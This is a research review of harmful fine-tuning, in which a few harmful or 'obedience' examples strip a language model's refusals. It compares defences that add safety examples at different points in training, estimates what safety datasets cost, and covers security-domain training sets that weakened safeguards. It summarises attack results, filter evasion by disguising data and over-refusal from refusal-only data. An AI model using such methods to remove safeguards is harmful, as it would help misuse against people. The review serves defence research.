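# How the subject matter of safety examples affects a language model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning

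## Harmful fine-tuning and the safety examples used against it

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained language model on data that includes harmful examples, after which the model complies with requests it used to refuse. One defence is to train the model on safety examples as well, each pairing a request with a safe answer, so that it keeps or recovers its safeguards, meaning its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. These examples could cover security-sensitive topics, where a harmful answer could do damage, such as weapons, hacking, fraud or self-harm. They could also be general text, such as ordinary questions and answers about cooking or spreadsheets, with some safety-minded advice worked into the answers.

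Developers build safeguards late in a model's training. The model first learns from an enormous body of text, and only then does its developer use example answers and human ratings to teach it to follow instructions and turn down harmful ones. Fine-tuning carries on from there with a much smaller set of examples for a particular job. Each example holds a request *u* and the wanted answer *a*, often with a standing instruction (a system prompt) in front. Training changes the model's weights θ, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make the wanted answers more probable. For *m* examples it looks for the change Δθ that minimises

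$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta).$$

This formula does not distinguish good answers from bad ones, so the same mechanism moves the weights towards refusal when an answer in the data is safe and towards compliance when it is harmful.

People outside the developer's company can fine-tune a model in two ways. With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data, and the provider trains and hosts the model without releasing the weights. With an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series, the publisher releases the weights, and anyone with the hardware can train them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the one used most in the early research, is closing. According to a May 2026 update to *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), the company no longer takes new fine-tuning customers. Existing customers have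 until January 6, 2027 to start training jobs, according to a notice quoted in a developer-forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The problem extends beyond OpenAI, however. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes such services as common among the large providers, and publishers cannot recall weights they have already released.

### Scoring a model's answers

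Researchers measure the damage by giving the model a list of harmful requests and counting the safe or harmful answers. The safety rate is the percentage of test requests on security-sensitive topics that receive a safe answer. *Buckle Up* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses it in the experiments that bear most directly on the subject matter of safety examples. The harmful score is the percentage of test answers that a judge, usually another model, rates as harmful. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) computes it from 1,000 requests that were not in the model's training data. The attack success rate is the percentage of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. It is the same as the harmful score when each attempt is a single test request.

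Results from different papers are rarely comparable, partly because the papers judge answers differently. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey since extended into 2026, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that some groups use a moderation model to flag harmful answers, others have GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 5, and at least one searches answers for specific strings. These methods also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested the moderation model that Chen's group uses, and it missed 7.71% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. If those rates held for test answers, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a harmful score of nearly 4. The safety rate and the harmful score also don't have to add up to 100, since a garbled answer may count as neither safe nor harmful.

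### What a few harmful examples do

This research began with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20 and tested it on 330 harmful requests in 11 harm categories. The share of answers that the judge gave the worst mark for harmfulness rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples (five weight updates) and to 80.3% with fifty. In the same month, Yang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Shadow Alignment* that 100 harmful examples undid the safeguards of eight open-weight models from five organisations, while the models still answered ordinary questions properly.

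Those training sets were tiny but entirely harmful. A customer's data is more likely to contain a small share of harmful examples among many harmless ones. Chen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 2,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of labelling the sentiment of sentences. The harmful score was 23.1 with no harmful examples, 32.9 with a harmful share of 10% and 38.8 with 20%. Accuracy on the labelling task stayed between 90% and 92%, so a customer who checked only the task would not notice the change. The newer Qwen2.5-7B did no better, scoring 33.1 with a harmful share of 10%.

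The 23.1 at a harmful share of zero shows that harmless data does damage too. Qi and colleagues had already seen this in 2023, when one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful score from 5.5% to 31.8%. They also wrote ten examples that had no harmful content but trained the model to regard itself as absolutely obedient. Fine-tuning on those raised the score to 87.3%.

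GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are now outdated. Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google began filtering harmful examples out of uploaded data after the first attacks, and that attackers have since got harmful data past such filters by disguising it. The survey lists successful attacks up to October 2025, including some that use reinforcement learning, where the model trains on rewards for its own answers instead of on prewritten answers.

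### Who controls what

Huang and colleagues set out a threat model for fine-tuning services, describing what the customer and the provider can each do. The customer chooses the data, but only the provider controls the training procedure, and the provider may also filter or alter the data. Some customers upload harmful examples on purpose, but Huang and colleagues think customers more often collect them by accident and cannot or do not screen them out. Liu and colleagues add a third party, a contributor who slips harmful examples into a crowdsourced dataset that somebody else will use. In all these cases, a defence has to keep the harmful score low after fine-tuning without making the model worse at the customer's task.

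A defender can add safety examples before, during or after the harmful training. Liu and colleagues tested each timing separately, then all three together. They set the share of harmful examples at 10% and used an equal number of safety examples. The safety examples were rewritten general text, meaning ordinary questions whose answers the researchers had revised to include safety-minded wording and advice. The safety rates below are for Llama-3-8B after training on explicitly harmful examples.

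| Point of defence | Order of training | Who controls it | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Customer's data, including harmful examples | – | 15.2% |
| Before | Safety set, then customer's data | Service provider; publisher of open weights | 44.6% |
| During | Safety set mixed into customer's data | Service provider | 83.6% |
| After | Customer's data, then safety set | Service provider | 91.7% |
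| All three | Safety set at every point | Service provider | 99.2% |

The order was the same in three other models. Liu and colleagues attribute it to recency, meaning that the last training a model receives influences it most. The figure for all three points also reflects three rounds of safety training, while the others reflect one.

This ordering disadvantages publishers of open weights. A service provider controls all three points, but a publisher controls only the first, which is the weakest in the table, and an attacker who downloads the weights has no reason to add safety examples at the other two. A company that fine-tunes open weights in good faith on purchased data is in a better position because it controls the second and third points itself.

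Providers have reasons not to leave all safety training until a customer fine-tunes the model. Huang and colleagues point out that repeating full safety training after every customer's job is too expensive and may spoil the customization the customer paid for. Mixing safety examples in during fine-tuning becomes more expensive as the customer's data grows, and it doesn't fully prevent the damage. When Qi and colleagues mixed 10, 50 and 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful score fell from 91.8% to 72.1%, 26.4% and 23.0%, respectively, compared with 1.8% for the untouched model. By contrast, the developer pays for safety training before release only once.

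### Four properties of a safety example

A safety example has a subject, a kind of answer (a refusal, a warning or safe help), a wording and a format. These properties are easy to confuse when comparing safety sets. Each row of the table changes one property of a harmless example, in which the request is "How do I get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt?" and the answer is "Rinse it in cold water, then rub in a little washing-up liquid."

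| Property changed | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How can I tell whether an email from my bank is a fraud? | Ring the bank on the number printed on your card and ask. |
| Kind of answer | How do I get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt? | I'm sorry, but I can't help with stains. |
| Wording | How do I get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt? | A safe and responsible way is to rinse it in cold water, then rub in a little washing-up liquid. |
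| Format | Reply in numbered steps. How do I get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt? | 1. Rinse it in cold water. 2. Rub in a little washing-up liquid. |

The first row is on a security-sensitive topic and contains no refusal. The second contains a refusal on a harmless topic, and a set full of such examples would teach over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. An example's subject is therefore separate from whether it contains a refusal, although sensitive subjects and refusals usually occur together in practice. The safety examples that Qi and colleagues mixed in were all harmful requests with refusals. They clearly helped, but the result doesn't show whether the subject or the refusal was responsible. Format may matter too. Huang and colleagues cite a defence in which safety examples seemed to protect better when they copied the layout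 and prompting style of the customer's data.

The field's terms are also confusing. "Security" in this literature usually covers harmful requests on any topic, not only computer security. Liu and colleagues, for example, take their "security-domain" test requests from AdvBench and BeaverTails, two general collections of harmful requests. They also call general text "commonsense" text and harmful fine-tuning "jailbreaking", a word that elsewhere mostly refers to tricks in the prompt.

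### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model; higher means more unexpected. The model reads a text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given the tokens before it. For a text *X* of *n* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}(X)=e^{-A},\qquad A=\frac{\log p_\theta(x_1\mid x_0)+\log p_\theta(x_2\mid x_0,x_1)+\cdots+\log p_\theta(x_n\mid x_0,\dots,x_{n-1})}{n},$$

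where *A* is the average logarithm of the tokens' probabilities and *x*₀ stands for whatever comes before the first scored token. Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079, with an average of −1.386, and exp(1.386) is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A second model that gave every token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2 on the same text.

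Perplexity is calculated from the same logarithms that fine-tuning works on, so a model still has something to learn from an answer with high perplexity. Liu and colleagues build their defence on this. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with safeguards intact, safe answers to harmful requests had the lowest perplexity and harmful answers the highest. After harmful fine-tuning, the order was reversed. They concluded that safe content is unfamiliar to a damaged model, and they rewrite general text to raise its perplexity. Their method is called CTRL. *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation* (2024) uses the same name for an earlier method, which rewrites text to lower its perplexity. The CTRL in the survey by Huang and colleagues is the earlier method.

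### Two expectations about subject matter

One would expect safety examples on the attacked topics to protect best, because they train the behaviour that the attack targets. Some evidence suggests that the strength of safeguards does depend on the subject. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened safety more in some harm categories than in others, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the worst affected. They suspected that the original safety training had covered these categories less well. Chen and colleagues tracked individual safety examples through harmful fine-tuning and found that the model repeatedly lost its safe answers to some of them, across different tasks and proportions of harmful data. These examples were often of kinds that were underrepresented in the safety set.

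A competing hypothesis is that general text may work as well, if refusal is a single behaviour shared across all topics. The evidence for this is that damage spreads between topics. Yang and colleagues kept illegal activity, hate speech and malware out of their harmful training data, but their models' safeguards failed on those topics too. More recently, Zhang and colleagues looked inside Llama-3-8B for two separate signals, one for recognising a harmful request and one for complying with a request. After harmless fine-tuning, the model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the compliance signal had risen markedly. If ordinary text can reduce a model's general reluctance to comply, it might also restore that reluctance when paired with the right answers.

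That last step is an inference. Zhang and colleagues studied only harmless fine-tuning, and the spread of damage across topics doesn't prove that protection spreads as easily. A model could also have one shared tendency to refuse that is weaker on particular subjects, which would fit all four sets of results. None of these experiments varied the subject of the safety examples while holding the kind of answer fixed. Liu and colleagues did test their defence with both general text and security-topic examples, on two models, and found little difference once they had rewritten both. They favour general text largely because it is plentiful and cheap, whereas they describe good safety data as scarce and expensive. By that argument, general text would be the better choice even if it protected slightly less well than security-topic examples.

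## Collecting safety examples on security-sensitive topics, and what they cost

Safety data on security-sensitive topics may be as scarce and expensive as Liu and colleagues believe, depending on how a builder collects it. Builders usually start by choosing a list of harm categories, then obtain prompts in each category and safe answers, check them, and finally remove duplicates and test items. People or models can do almost every step, and the price of an example depends mostly on which steps need an expert.

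Five published sets cover most of the available methods. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label a model's answers to harmful questions. The same Peking University group had GPT-4 assist the crowdworkers in its follow-up, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025). In *SAGE-RT*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used models to generate an entire set, SAGE, from a detailed list of harms. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) cut more than half a million public prompts down to 1,000 examples for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT to help build LibraChemQA, a set about how to make legal and banned chemicals.

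| Set | Harm categories | Size | Source of prompts | Source of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 14 | 99,734 question–answer pairs with 333,963 safety labels | Public collections | Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 19 | 265,000 pairs from 44,600 prompts | Mostly models | Three models of the same kind |
| SAGE | 279 or 320 (the paper gives both) | 51,000 pairs | Models | Models |
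| STAR-1 | 8 | 1,000 examples | 18 public collections | DeepSeek-R1 |
| LibraChemQA | One topic, with 633 legal and 633 banned compounds | 31,600 training items | Lists of compounds, rephrased by GPT | Answers rephrased by GPT |

The five groups intended their datasets for general safety training or content moderation. The datasets are therefore evidence about how to make safety examples, but not about how well those examples help a model resist harmful fine-tuning.

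### Choosing the harm categories

Most of these lists are too broad for a builder who is worried about weapons, hacking and fraud in particular. In BeaverTails, weapons share a category with drugs, and the guidelines for workers give hacking as an example of financial and property crime. PKU-SafeRLHF has a category for cybercrime but none for weapons, and STAR-1 has a category for neither. A set balanced across any of these lists could still contain hardly any examples on one of those topics. A builder can fix this by subdividing the list, as Kumar and colleagues did.

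The drawback of subdividing is that narrow categories overlap. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean that they always occurred together. Ji and colleagues also found that workers disagreed about which labels applied. Each harmful answer in the dataset also has a severity grade. People can deal with minor harms themselves, moderate harms need the authorities or a professional, and severe harms need national or international resources. Grades like these would let a builder have experts work on the worst subjects first.

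### Obtaining prompts

Reusing existing prompts is the cheapest way to collect safety examples. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues took harmful questions from two public collections, one of them Anthropic's record of people trying to provoke a model into harmful answers. They kept only the opening question of each conversation and added context where it was too short to make sense. This left 16,851 different prompts. Two years later, the group criticized this approach because prompts gathered from the internet were limited in quality and variety and could leave some harm categories nearly empty.

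Models wrote 77.6% of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers first wrote many examples by hand, selected 30 for each harm category across three grades of severity, and drafted safety guidelines for each category. They then gave a model the examples, grades and guidelines and told it to write three questions of increasing severity, each breaking a guideline. One of the two models they used was an "uncensored" version of WizardLM, and the other had been trained only on ordinary instructions. Finally, a model added an invented reason for asking. For example, it added a factory owner complaining about treatment fees to a question about dumping industrial wastewater. This step raised the average prompt length from 18.5 to 28.13 tokens.

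The more recent *SSP-Bench* (2026) uses a similar method to make test prompts. Its generator draws on public collections and reports of real AI incidents, and is instructed to cover the same harms without copying the source. Each prompt can be at most three sentences, since real users rarely write long ones. The method should work equally well for training prompts.

People can write prompts from scratch, but the work is a burden on them as well as an expense. *AART* (2023), an early system for generating such prompts automatically, lists fatigue and exposure to harmful content among the burdens on human writers. It adds that the burden is especially heavy for people from marginalised communities, whose experience makes their contributions valuable.

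### Obtaining safe answers

Much of the public data consists of harmful prompts with harmful answers. Alpaca-7B wrote the answers in BeaverTails, and 55.36% of the labels on them are "unsafe". Ji and colleagues needed both safe and unsafe answers because they were training models to tell good answers from bad ones. Only the safe answers are usable in a safety set. The rest needs careful handling because it can be used as is for harmful fine-tuning, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their data could train a harmful assistant.

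Whether an example counts as safe depends on the question and answer together. A question about stealing from a shop is harmful, but the pair is safe if the answer warns the user that theft is illegal and gives no method. Someone building a dataset can therefore choose between a plain refusal and a more useful answer.

A plain refusal takes little work to produce because one sentence fits every prompt. The writer doesn't need to know chemistry to decline a question about poison, and the checker only has to confirm that the response declines. Wang and colleagues automated the whole step for STAR-1. GPT-4o sorted each prompt into one or more of the eight categories, and DeepSeek-R1 then received the prompt and a written policy for its category. When asked to write an email that tricks people into giving up their bank details, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that the privacy policy required a refusal,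 then refused in one sentence.

A detailed answer takes much more knowledge to write than a refusal. In the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, one sample prompt is about using sulfuric acid to hurt someone. The plain refusal ranks below an answer that refuses and also explains why the acid is dangerous and what to do if it touches the skin. The BeaverTails guidelines likewise rank advice, facts and legal information above a bare refusal. But each added fact could be wrong, and the same guidelines treat wrong safety advice as harmful. A model can draft a detailed answer for about the price of a refusal, but someone still has to check that the first-aid advice is correct, that it leaves out nothing important and that none of the detail helps an attacker.

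LibraChemQA shows why safety examples can't all be refusals. When Zhang and colleagues trained a chemistry model only on refusals about banned compounds, it began refusing most questions about legal ones too. The best overall results came with about one legal example for every two banned ones. With legal examples included, their model blocked 96.11% of requests for banned compounds and allowed 63.67% of requests for legal ones. The Llama-2 model they started from blocked 94.57% and allowed 48.59%. Both figures for legal compounds may be too low, because the scoring counted any answer containing a word such as "toxic" or "hazardous" as blocked, even if it was a correct answer with a proper warning.

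### Checking

Much of the early cost of building BeaverTails came from agreeing on what "safe" meant. A contractor, AIJet Data, selected 70 full-time workers from a pool of about 200. Each had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test, but the researchers still rejected every batch from the first two weeks. If all 70 were already working, the rejected batches took 5,600 hours and cost between $39,000 and $51,000 at the wages Ji and colleagues report.

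Workers had trouble because they had to judge safety and rank the answers at the same time. The researchers split the task, so that workers first checked each pair against the 14 harm categories and then ranked the answers. Over two months, the workers' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90%. The researchers inspected a sample of at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch if they agreed with 90% of the sample. Even so, workers agreed with each other on whether a pair was safe only 81.68% of the time.

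For PKU-SafeRLHF, the group employed 28 workers and showed them GPT-4's verdict and reasoning on every pair. Human inspection then became the bottleneck, so the group used GPT-4 for the first inspection as well. GPT-4 checked 20% of each batch, and at least 80% of those items had to pass. A human team then checked 10% and the researchers checked between 5% and 10%, each with a pass mark of 85%. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time and the crowdworkers agreed with them 83.8% of the time, which suggests that a model can do much of the routine checking. The two figures aren't independent, though, because the workers had seen GPT-4's verdicts. Ji and colleagues kept human checks throughout, partly because models often refuse to discuss sensitive material.

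The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines classify a question as "unmarkable" if it needs expert knowledge of coding, finance, computer science or physics, so general workers have a reason to set aside technical questions, including some of the most dangerous ones. The group concludes that extending the data in high-risk fields such as law, medicine and finance requires experts.

Expert checking is slower. In *SciHazard* (2026), a test of how models handle dangerous scientific requests, three experts with matching backgrounds assessed each answer independently, and two rounds of review followed. The longest step was fact-checking, for which the experts consulted papers, patents and the web. They also judged whether the procedure in an answer would work in practice or lacked a critical step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls experts "non-negotiable" for safety-critical evaluation and recommends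 crowdworkers for simple preferences.

### Removing duplicates and test items

Many of the prompts in public collections are copied from other collections. Wang and colleagues gathered 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources, and only 40,961 were left after they removed duplicates. To find the duplicates, they looked for shared sequences of words, shared distinctive words, and similar meaning as measured by a language model. Comparing meaning can catch a question that somebody has completely reworded.

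DeepSeek-R1 then answered all 40,961 prompts, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning. 2,368 answers earned full marks on all three. To cut these to 1,000 while keeping them varied, Wang and colleagues repeatedly discarded the most over-represented example. They measured over-representation by multiplying the share of examples from the same source by the share in the same harm category, so an example from a source supplying 20% of the set and a category making up 30% would score 0.06. They did not discard examples from sources or categories with below-average shares.

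The sources of STAR-1 include HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which other researchers use to test models, and BeaverTails, from which Liu and colleagues took requests to test their own defence. Anyone who trains on prompts from these collections has to remove those prompts from later tests, or the safety rate will partly reflect memorization.

The LibraChemQA test questions are new rephrasings, but they concern the same 1,266 compounds as the training data. Zhang and colleagues fairly describe this as a test of whether the model can handle new wording. It can't show whether the model would refuse to help with a banned compound that was missing from the list. To test that, a builder would have to keep some compounds out of training altogether, not just remove identical wording. The same applies to types of fraud or malware.

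### Published prices

Safety researchers publish hourly wages more often than the total cost of a dataset. BeaverTails workers earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour and PKU-SafeRLHF workers between $8.02 and $9.07, in both cases about two to two and a half times the local minimum wage. Neither paper gives the total cost of its dataset.

Projects in related fields also report how long the work took. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice in Chinese, students drafted questions and legal experts reviewed them. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean legal test, experts revised and evaluated answers. *SafeTutors* (2026) employed undergraduates to check tutoring dialogues in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025), people copied reactions out of published figures, from scratch or by correcting a model's attempt. The costs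 per item below are calculated from the reported pay and time.

| Work | Hourly pay | Time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students draft a legal question (*LexPilot*) | $7 | 6 minutes | $0.70 |
| Legal expert reviews a question (*LexPilot*) | $15 | 1.1 minutes | $0.28 |
| Undergraduate checks a short dialogue (*SafeTutors*) | $5 | 2.5 minutes | $0.21 |
| Legal expert revises or evaluates an answer (*KoBLEX*) | about $30 | 1.9 minutes | $0.94 |
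| Annotator extracts reactions from a figure by hand (chemical literature) | $30 | at least 24 minutes | at least $12 |

The table is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because none of these jobs involved writing safe answers on dangerous subjects. None of the rates are for specialists in biology or computer security either. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) covers biomedicine but gives only relative costs. It counts a medical doctor's time as five times as expensive as a junior researcher's, and a senior researcher's as twice as expensive as a junior's. *SafeTutors* paid doctoral students $15 an hour, three times the undergraduate rate.

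In the chemistry project, model calls cost $0.1106 per figure with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. That covers several models working together to interpret an image, so a short written refusal should cost less.

### Working out the cost of a set

For a set of *n* examples, the total cost is

$$C = n\,(p + a + k) + hw,$$

where *p*, *a* and *k* are the costs of one prompt, one answer and the checks on them, *h* is the number of expert hours needed however large the set is, and *w* is the expert's hourly pay. The fixed hours go on the category list, the guidelines and the first handwritten examples. Two experts in *LexPilot* spent 14 hours between them on 72 model questions, so 40 hours is a modest allowance for the whole job.

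The estimates below assume that experts earn $30 an hour and that each prompt or answer a model writes costs $0.11. A crowdworker's check takes 2.5 minutes and costs $0.42 at $10 an hour, the rate *SafeTutors* paid. Writing a detailed answer takes an expert 24 minutes, the least time the chemistry annotators needed, and costs $12. Three experts then check the answer for five minutes each, which costs $7.50 in total. The five minutes are a guess, set higher than the legal experts' time because these checkers have to look up facts.

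| Method | Prompt | Answer | Checks | 500 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes prompts and refusals, crowdworker checks | $0.11 | $0.11 | $0.42 | $1,520 | $4,400 |
| Person writes prompts, one stock refusal for all, crowdworker checks | $0.70 | $0 | $0.42 | $1,760 | $6,800 |
| Model drafts detailed answers, three experts check | $0.11 | $0.11 | $7.50 | $5,060 | $39,800 |
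| Expert writes detailed answers, three experts check | $0.11 | $12.00 | $7.50 | $11,005 | $99,250 |

For 500 expert-written answers, for example, the sum is 500 × $19.61 + 40 × $30 = $11,005.

When a model writes the refusals, fixed expert time is the largest cost for a set of 500 examples, at $1,200 out of $1,520. At 5,000 examples, the crowdworkers' checks cost more than the expert time and make up nearly half the total. Even free model calls would reduce the cost of the larger set only from $4,400 to $3,300. When experts write the answers, their writing time accounts for over half the total at either size. Having a model draft the answers saves about 60% on the larger set, and almost all of the remaining cost is expert checking.

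Two of the table's assumptions could be very wrong. The first is the rate of $30 an hour, since specialists in virology or software exploits may well charge more. At $100 an hour, 5,000 expert-written examples would cost about $330,000, while the cost of the model-written refusals would rise only to $7,200. The second is that a builder keeps every example. Wang and colleagues generated about 41 answers for each one they kept, so at $0.11 per answer, generating the answers for each kept example would cost about $4.50 before any scoring. Strict filtering can therefore make even automatic refusals fairly expensive, although a builder who accepts slightly lower scores would discard far fewer answers.

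### How scarce the data is

Researchers who call safety data scarce or expensive seldom quantify the claim. Both Peking University papers describe large-scale labelling as costly, and Kumar and colleagues call existing data insufficient and expensive, but none of them gives a figure. The survey *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) likewise says only that manual collection is resource-intensive.

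Wang and colleagues found nearly 41,000 different harmful prompts in public collections, but GPT-4o gave full marks to only 2,368 answers, so the same pool couldn't have supplied a set of 5,000 at that standard. Child abuse and animal abuse are under-represented in BeaverTails, and *TRIDENT*, another project that generates safety data automatically, says existing sets often fail to cover the full range of risks. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are both free to download, but their licences allow only non-commercial use, which is a problem for a company that wants to protect a paid fine-tuning service.

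A builder may not need a large set. *Efficacy of the SAGE-RT Dataset for Model Safety Alignment* claims in its abstract to get better results than with PKU-SafeRLHF from "only a fraction" of the data, but doesn't say there how small the fraction was. If a few hundred refusals are enough, price is a weak reason to use general text instead, because a set of 500 costs less than $2,000 by the estimates above. Price is a much stronger reason when the examples have to give detailed, correct help on dangerous subjects, because public sets contain little of that and experts have to check whatever a builder adds.

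## Checking that text on security topics does not weaken safeguards

Publicly available safety datasets contain little detailed help on dangerous subjects, so someone building a safety dataset might add existing technical material, such as malware reports, phishing exercises and solutions to hacking competitions. This material isn't protective just because it covers the right subject. Answers that explain how to carry out an attack can teach the model to explain attacks to anyone who asks.

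### Models trained on computer-security text

ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *CyberLLMInstruct*, collected 54,928 question–answer pairs from hacking competitions, academic papers, industry reports and databases of known software flaws. About 35% of the pairs concern malware and 25% concern phishing and similar deceptions. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models on these pairs. Accuracy on CyberMetric, a test of computer-security knowledge, reached 92.50%, but all seven models became less safe. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the model's instructions, fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

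ElZemity and colleagues call their data "pseudo-malicious". The answers contain no working attack code, but they include step-by-step descriptions and pseudo-code for tasks such as making malware. The experiment is therefore good evidence about attack instructions without working code, but weaker evidence about text that only teaches defence.

ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) repeated their experiment with different tests in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*. They trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek R1 8B on the same pairs. They then tested the models on 14,395 cases with garak, NVIDIA's open-source tool for attacking language models, and averaged five runs.

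The researchers also tried to make the data safer by having DeepSeek-R1 reword every pair to add warnings about misuse, statements about the law and an explanation of defensive uses, while keeping the technical content. They then trained fresh copies of the four models on the reworded pairs. The table shows the percentage of tests that Llama 3 8B failed.

| Category | What the tests include | Before fine-tuning | After original data | After reworded data |
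|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attempts to override instructions | 8.6 | 63.2 | 4.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Attempts to extract memorized text | 15.4 | 55.6 | 11.8 |
| Data and model poisoning | Requests for malware and toxic text | 11.8 | 69.5 | 11.5 |
| Improper output handling | Malicious requests, slurs and profanity | 8.4 | 48.5 | 4.7 |
| Excessive agency | Code and database injection | 12.8 | 61.8 | 9.3 |
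| Embedding weaknesses | Repetition and questions about prime numbers | 20.0 | 61.9 | 6.5 |
| Misinformation | False claims and invented software packages | 14.9 | 72.9 | 19.7 |

Across all four models, the original data raised failure rates by 40 to 64 percentage points. The tests count false claims and invented software packages as failures, as well as compliance with harmful requests. Failure rates rose sharply in the poisoning and output-handling categories, which are the closest to a harmful score.

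After training on the reworded data, all four models failed less often than before fine-tuning in every category except misinformation. But ElZemity and colleagues started from undamaged copies, so they didn't test whether reworded text can repair a damaged model. They also didn't test whether it protects a model against later harmful fine-tuning. Because they had no comparison set of general text with the same warnings, the security topics may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

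ElZemity and colleagues say that rewording preserves technical usefulness, but they give no usefulness scores for the models trained on reworded data. The time the models took to complete the tests is some reason to doubt the claim. Gemma 2 9B took 85 minutes before fine-tuning, 138 minutes after training on the original data and 80 minutes after training on the reworded data. They attribute the slower runs to detailed answers where the original model had quickly refused. By the same reasoning, the models trained on reworded data may have been faster because they were refusing again.

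### Six training sets compared

In another experiment, security text with defensive answers did far less damage to safeguards. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets and stopped each run at the same training loss to make the amount of learning comparable. They then tested the models on 80 harmful requests using three automated attacks, which search for wording that gets past a model's refusals. In a separate test, they gave each model 400 harmful requests directly. The last two columns give attack success rates.

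| Training data | Examples | Average of three attacks | Direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8% | 17.00% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 52,002 | 20.4% | 17.50% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% | 17.00% |
| Legal | 500 | 21.7% | 17.50% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% | 17.75% |
| LAT-Harmful | 4,948 | 42.5% | 57.00% |
| CB-Harmful | 4,994 | 61.7% | 62.25% |

Pandey and colleagues describe the legal and cybersecurity models as more vulnerable than the original, but the differences are tiny. The rise from 18.8% to 21.7% is seven more successes in 240 attempts (80 requests with three attacks each). With direct requests, the cybersecurity model gave 71 harmful answers out of 400, compared with 68 for the original. In a smaller test on Qwen 2.5 7B with one attack, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the success rate by 1 point, and fine-tuning on the cybersecurity data raised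 it by half a point.

The two harmful datasets also cover fraud or cybercrime, so their subjects overlap with those of the cybersecurity set, but their answers are very different. The sample answer from the cybersecurity set recommends anti-malware software, while the one from CB-Harmful starts explaining how to get around security measures. This fits the idea that the answers affect safeguards more than the topic does. The harmful sets are about ten times as large as the cybersecurity set, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Alpaca is even larger and did little damage.

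The cybersecurity set is harder to compare with ElZemity's data because ElZemity and colleagues trained on more than 100 times as many examples, for three full passes and at four times the learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. This heavier training could explain part of the much larger loss.

### Dataset properties linked to the damage

Pandey and colleagues also looked for dataset properties that could predict damage before training. Attack success was higher for datasets with longer, more toxic answers and with prompts that were more toxic, more negative and more varied in wording. It was lower for datasets whose answers were more varied in wording. The strongest correlations were 0.714 for answer length and −0.714 for variety of wording in the answers. Similarity in meaning between prompts and answers had almost no correlation with attack success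 (0.038).

These correlations come from only six datasets, two of which are openly harmful. Any property that separates those two from the rest will correlate with attack success, whether or not it causes the damage. For example, answers average 374 tokens in CB-Harmful and 123 in LAT-Harmful, compared with 56 in Alpaca, but that doesn't mean long safe answers are dangerous. The published p-values also match a calculation that treats the six datasets under three attacks as 18 separate observations. With six observations, a correlation of 0.714 would have a p-value above 0.1, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

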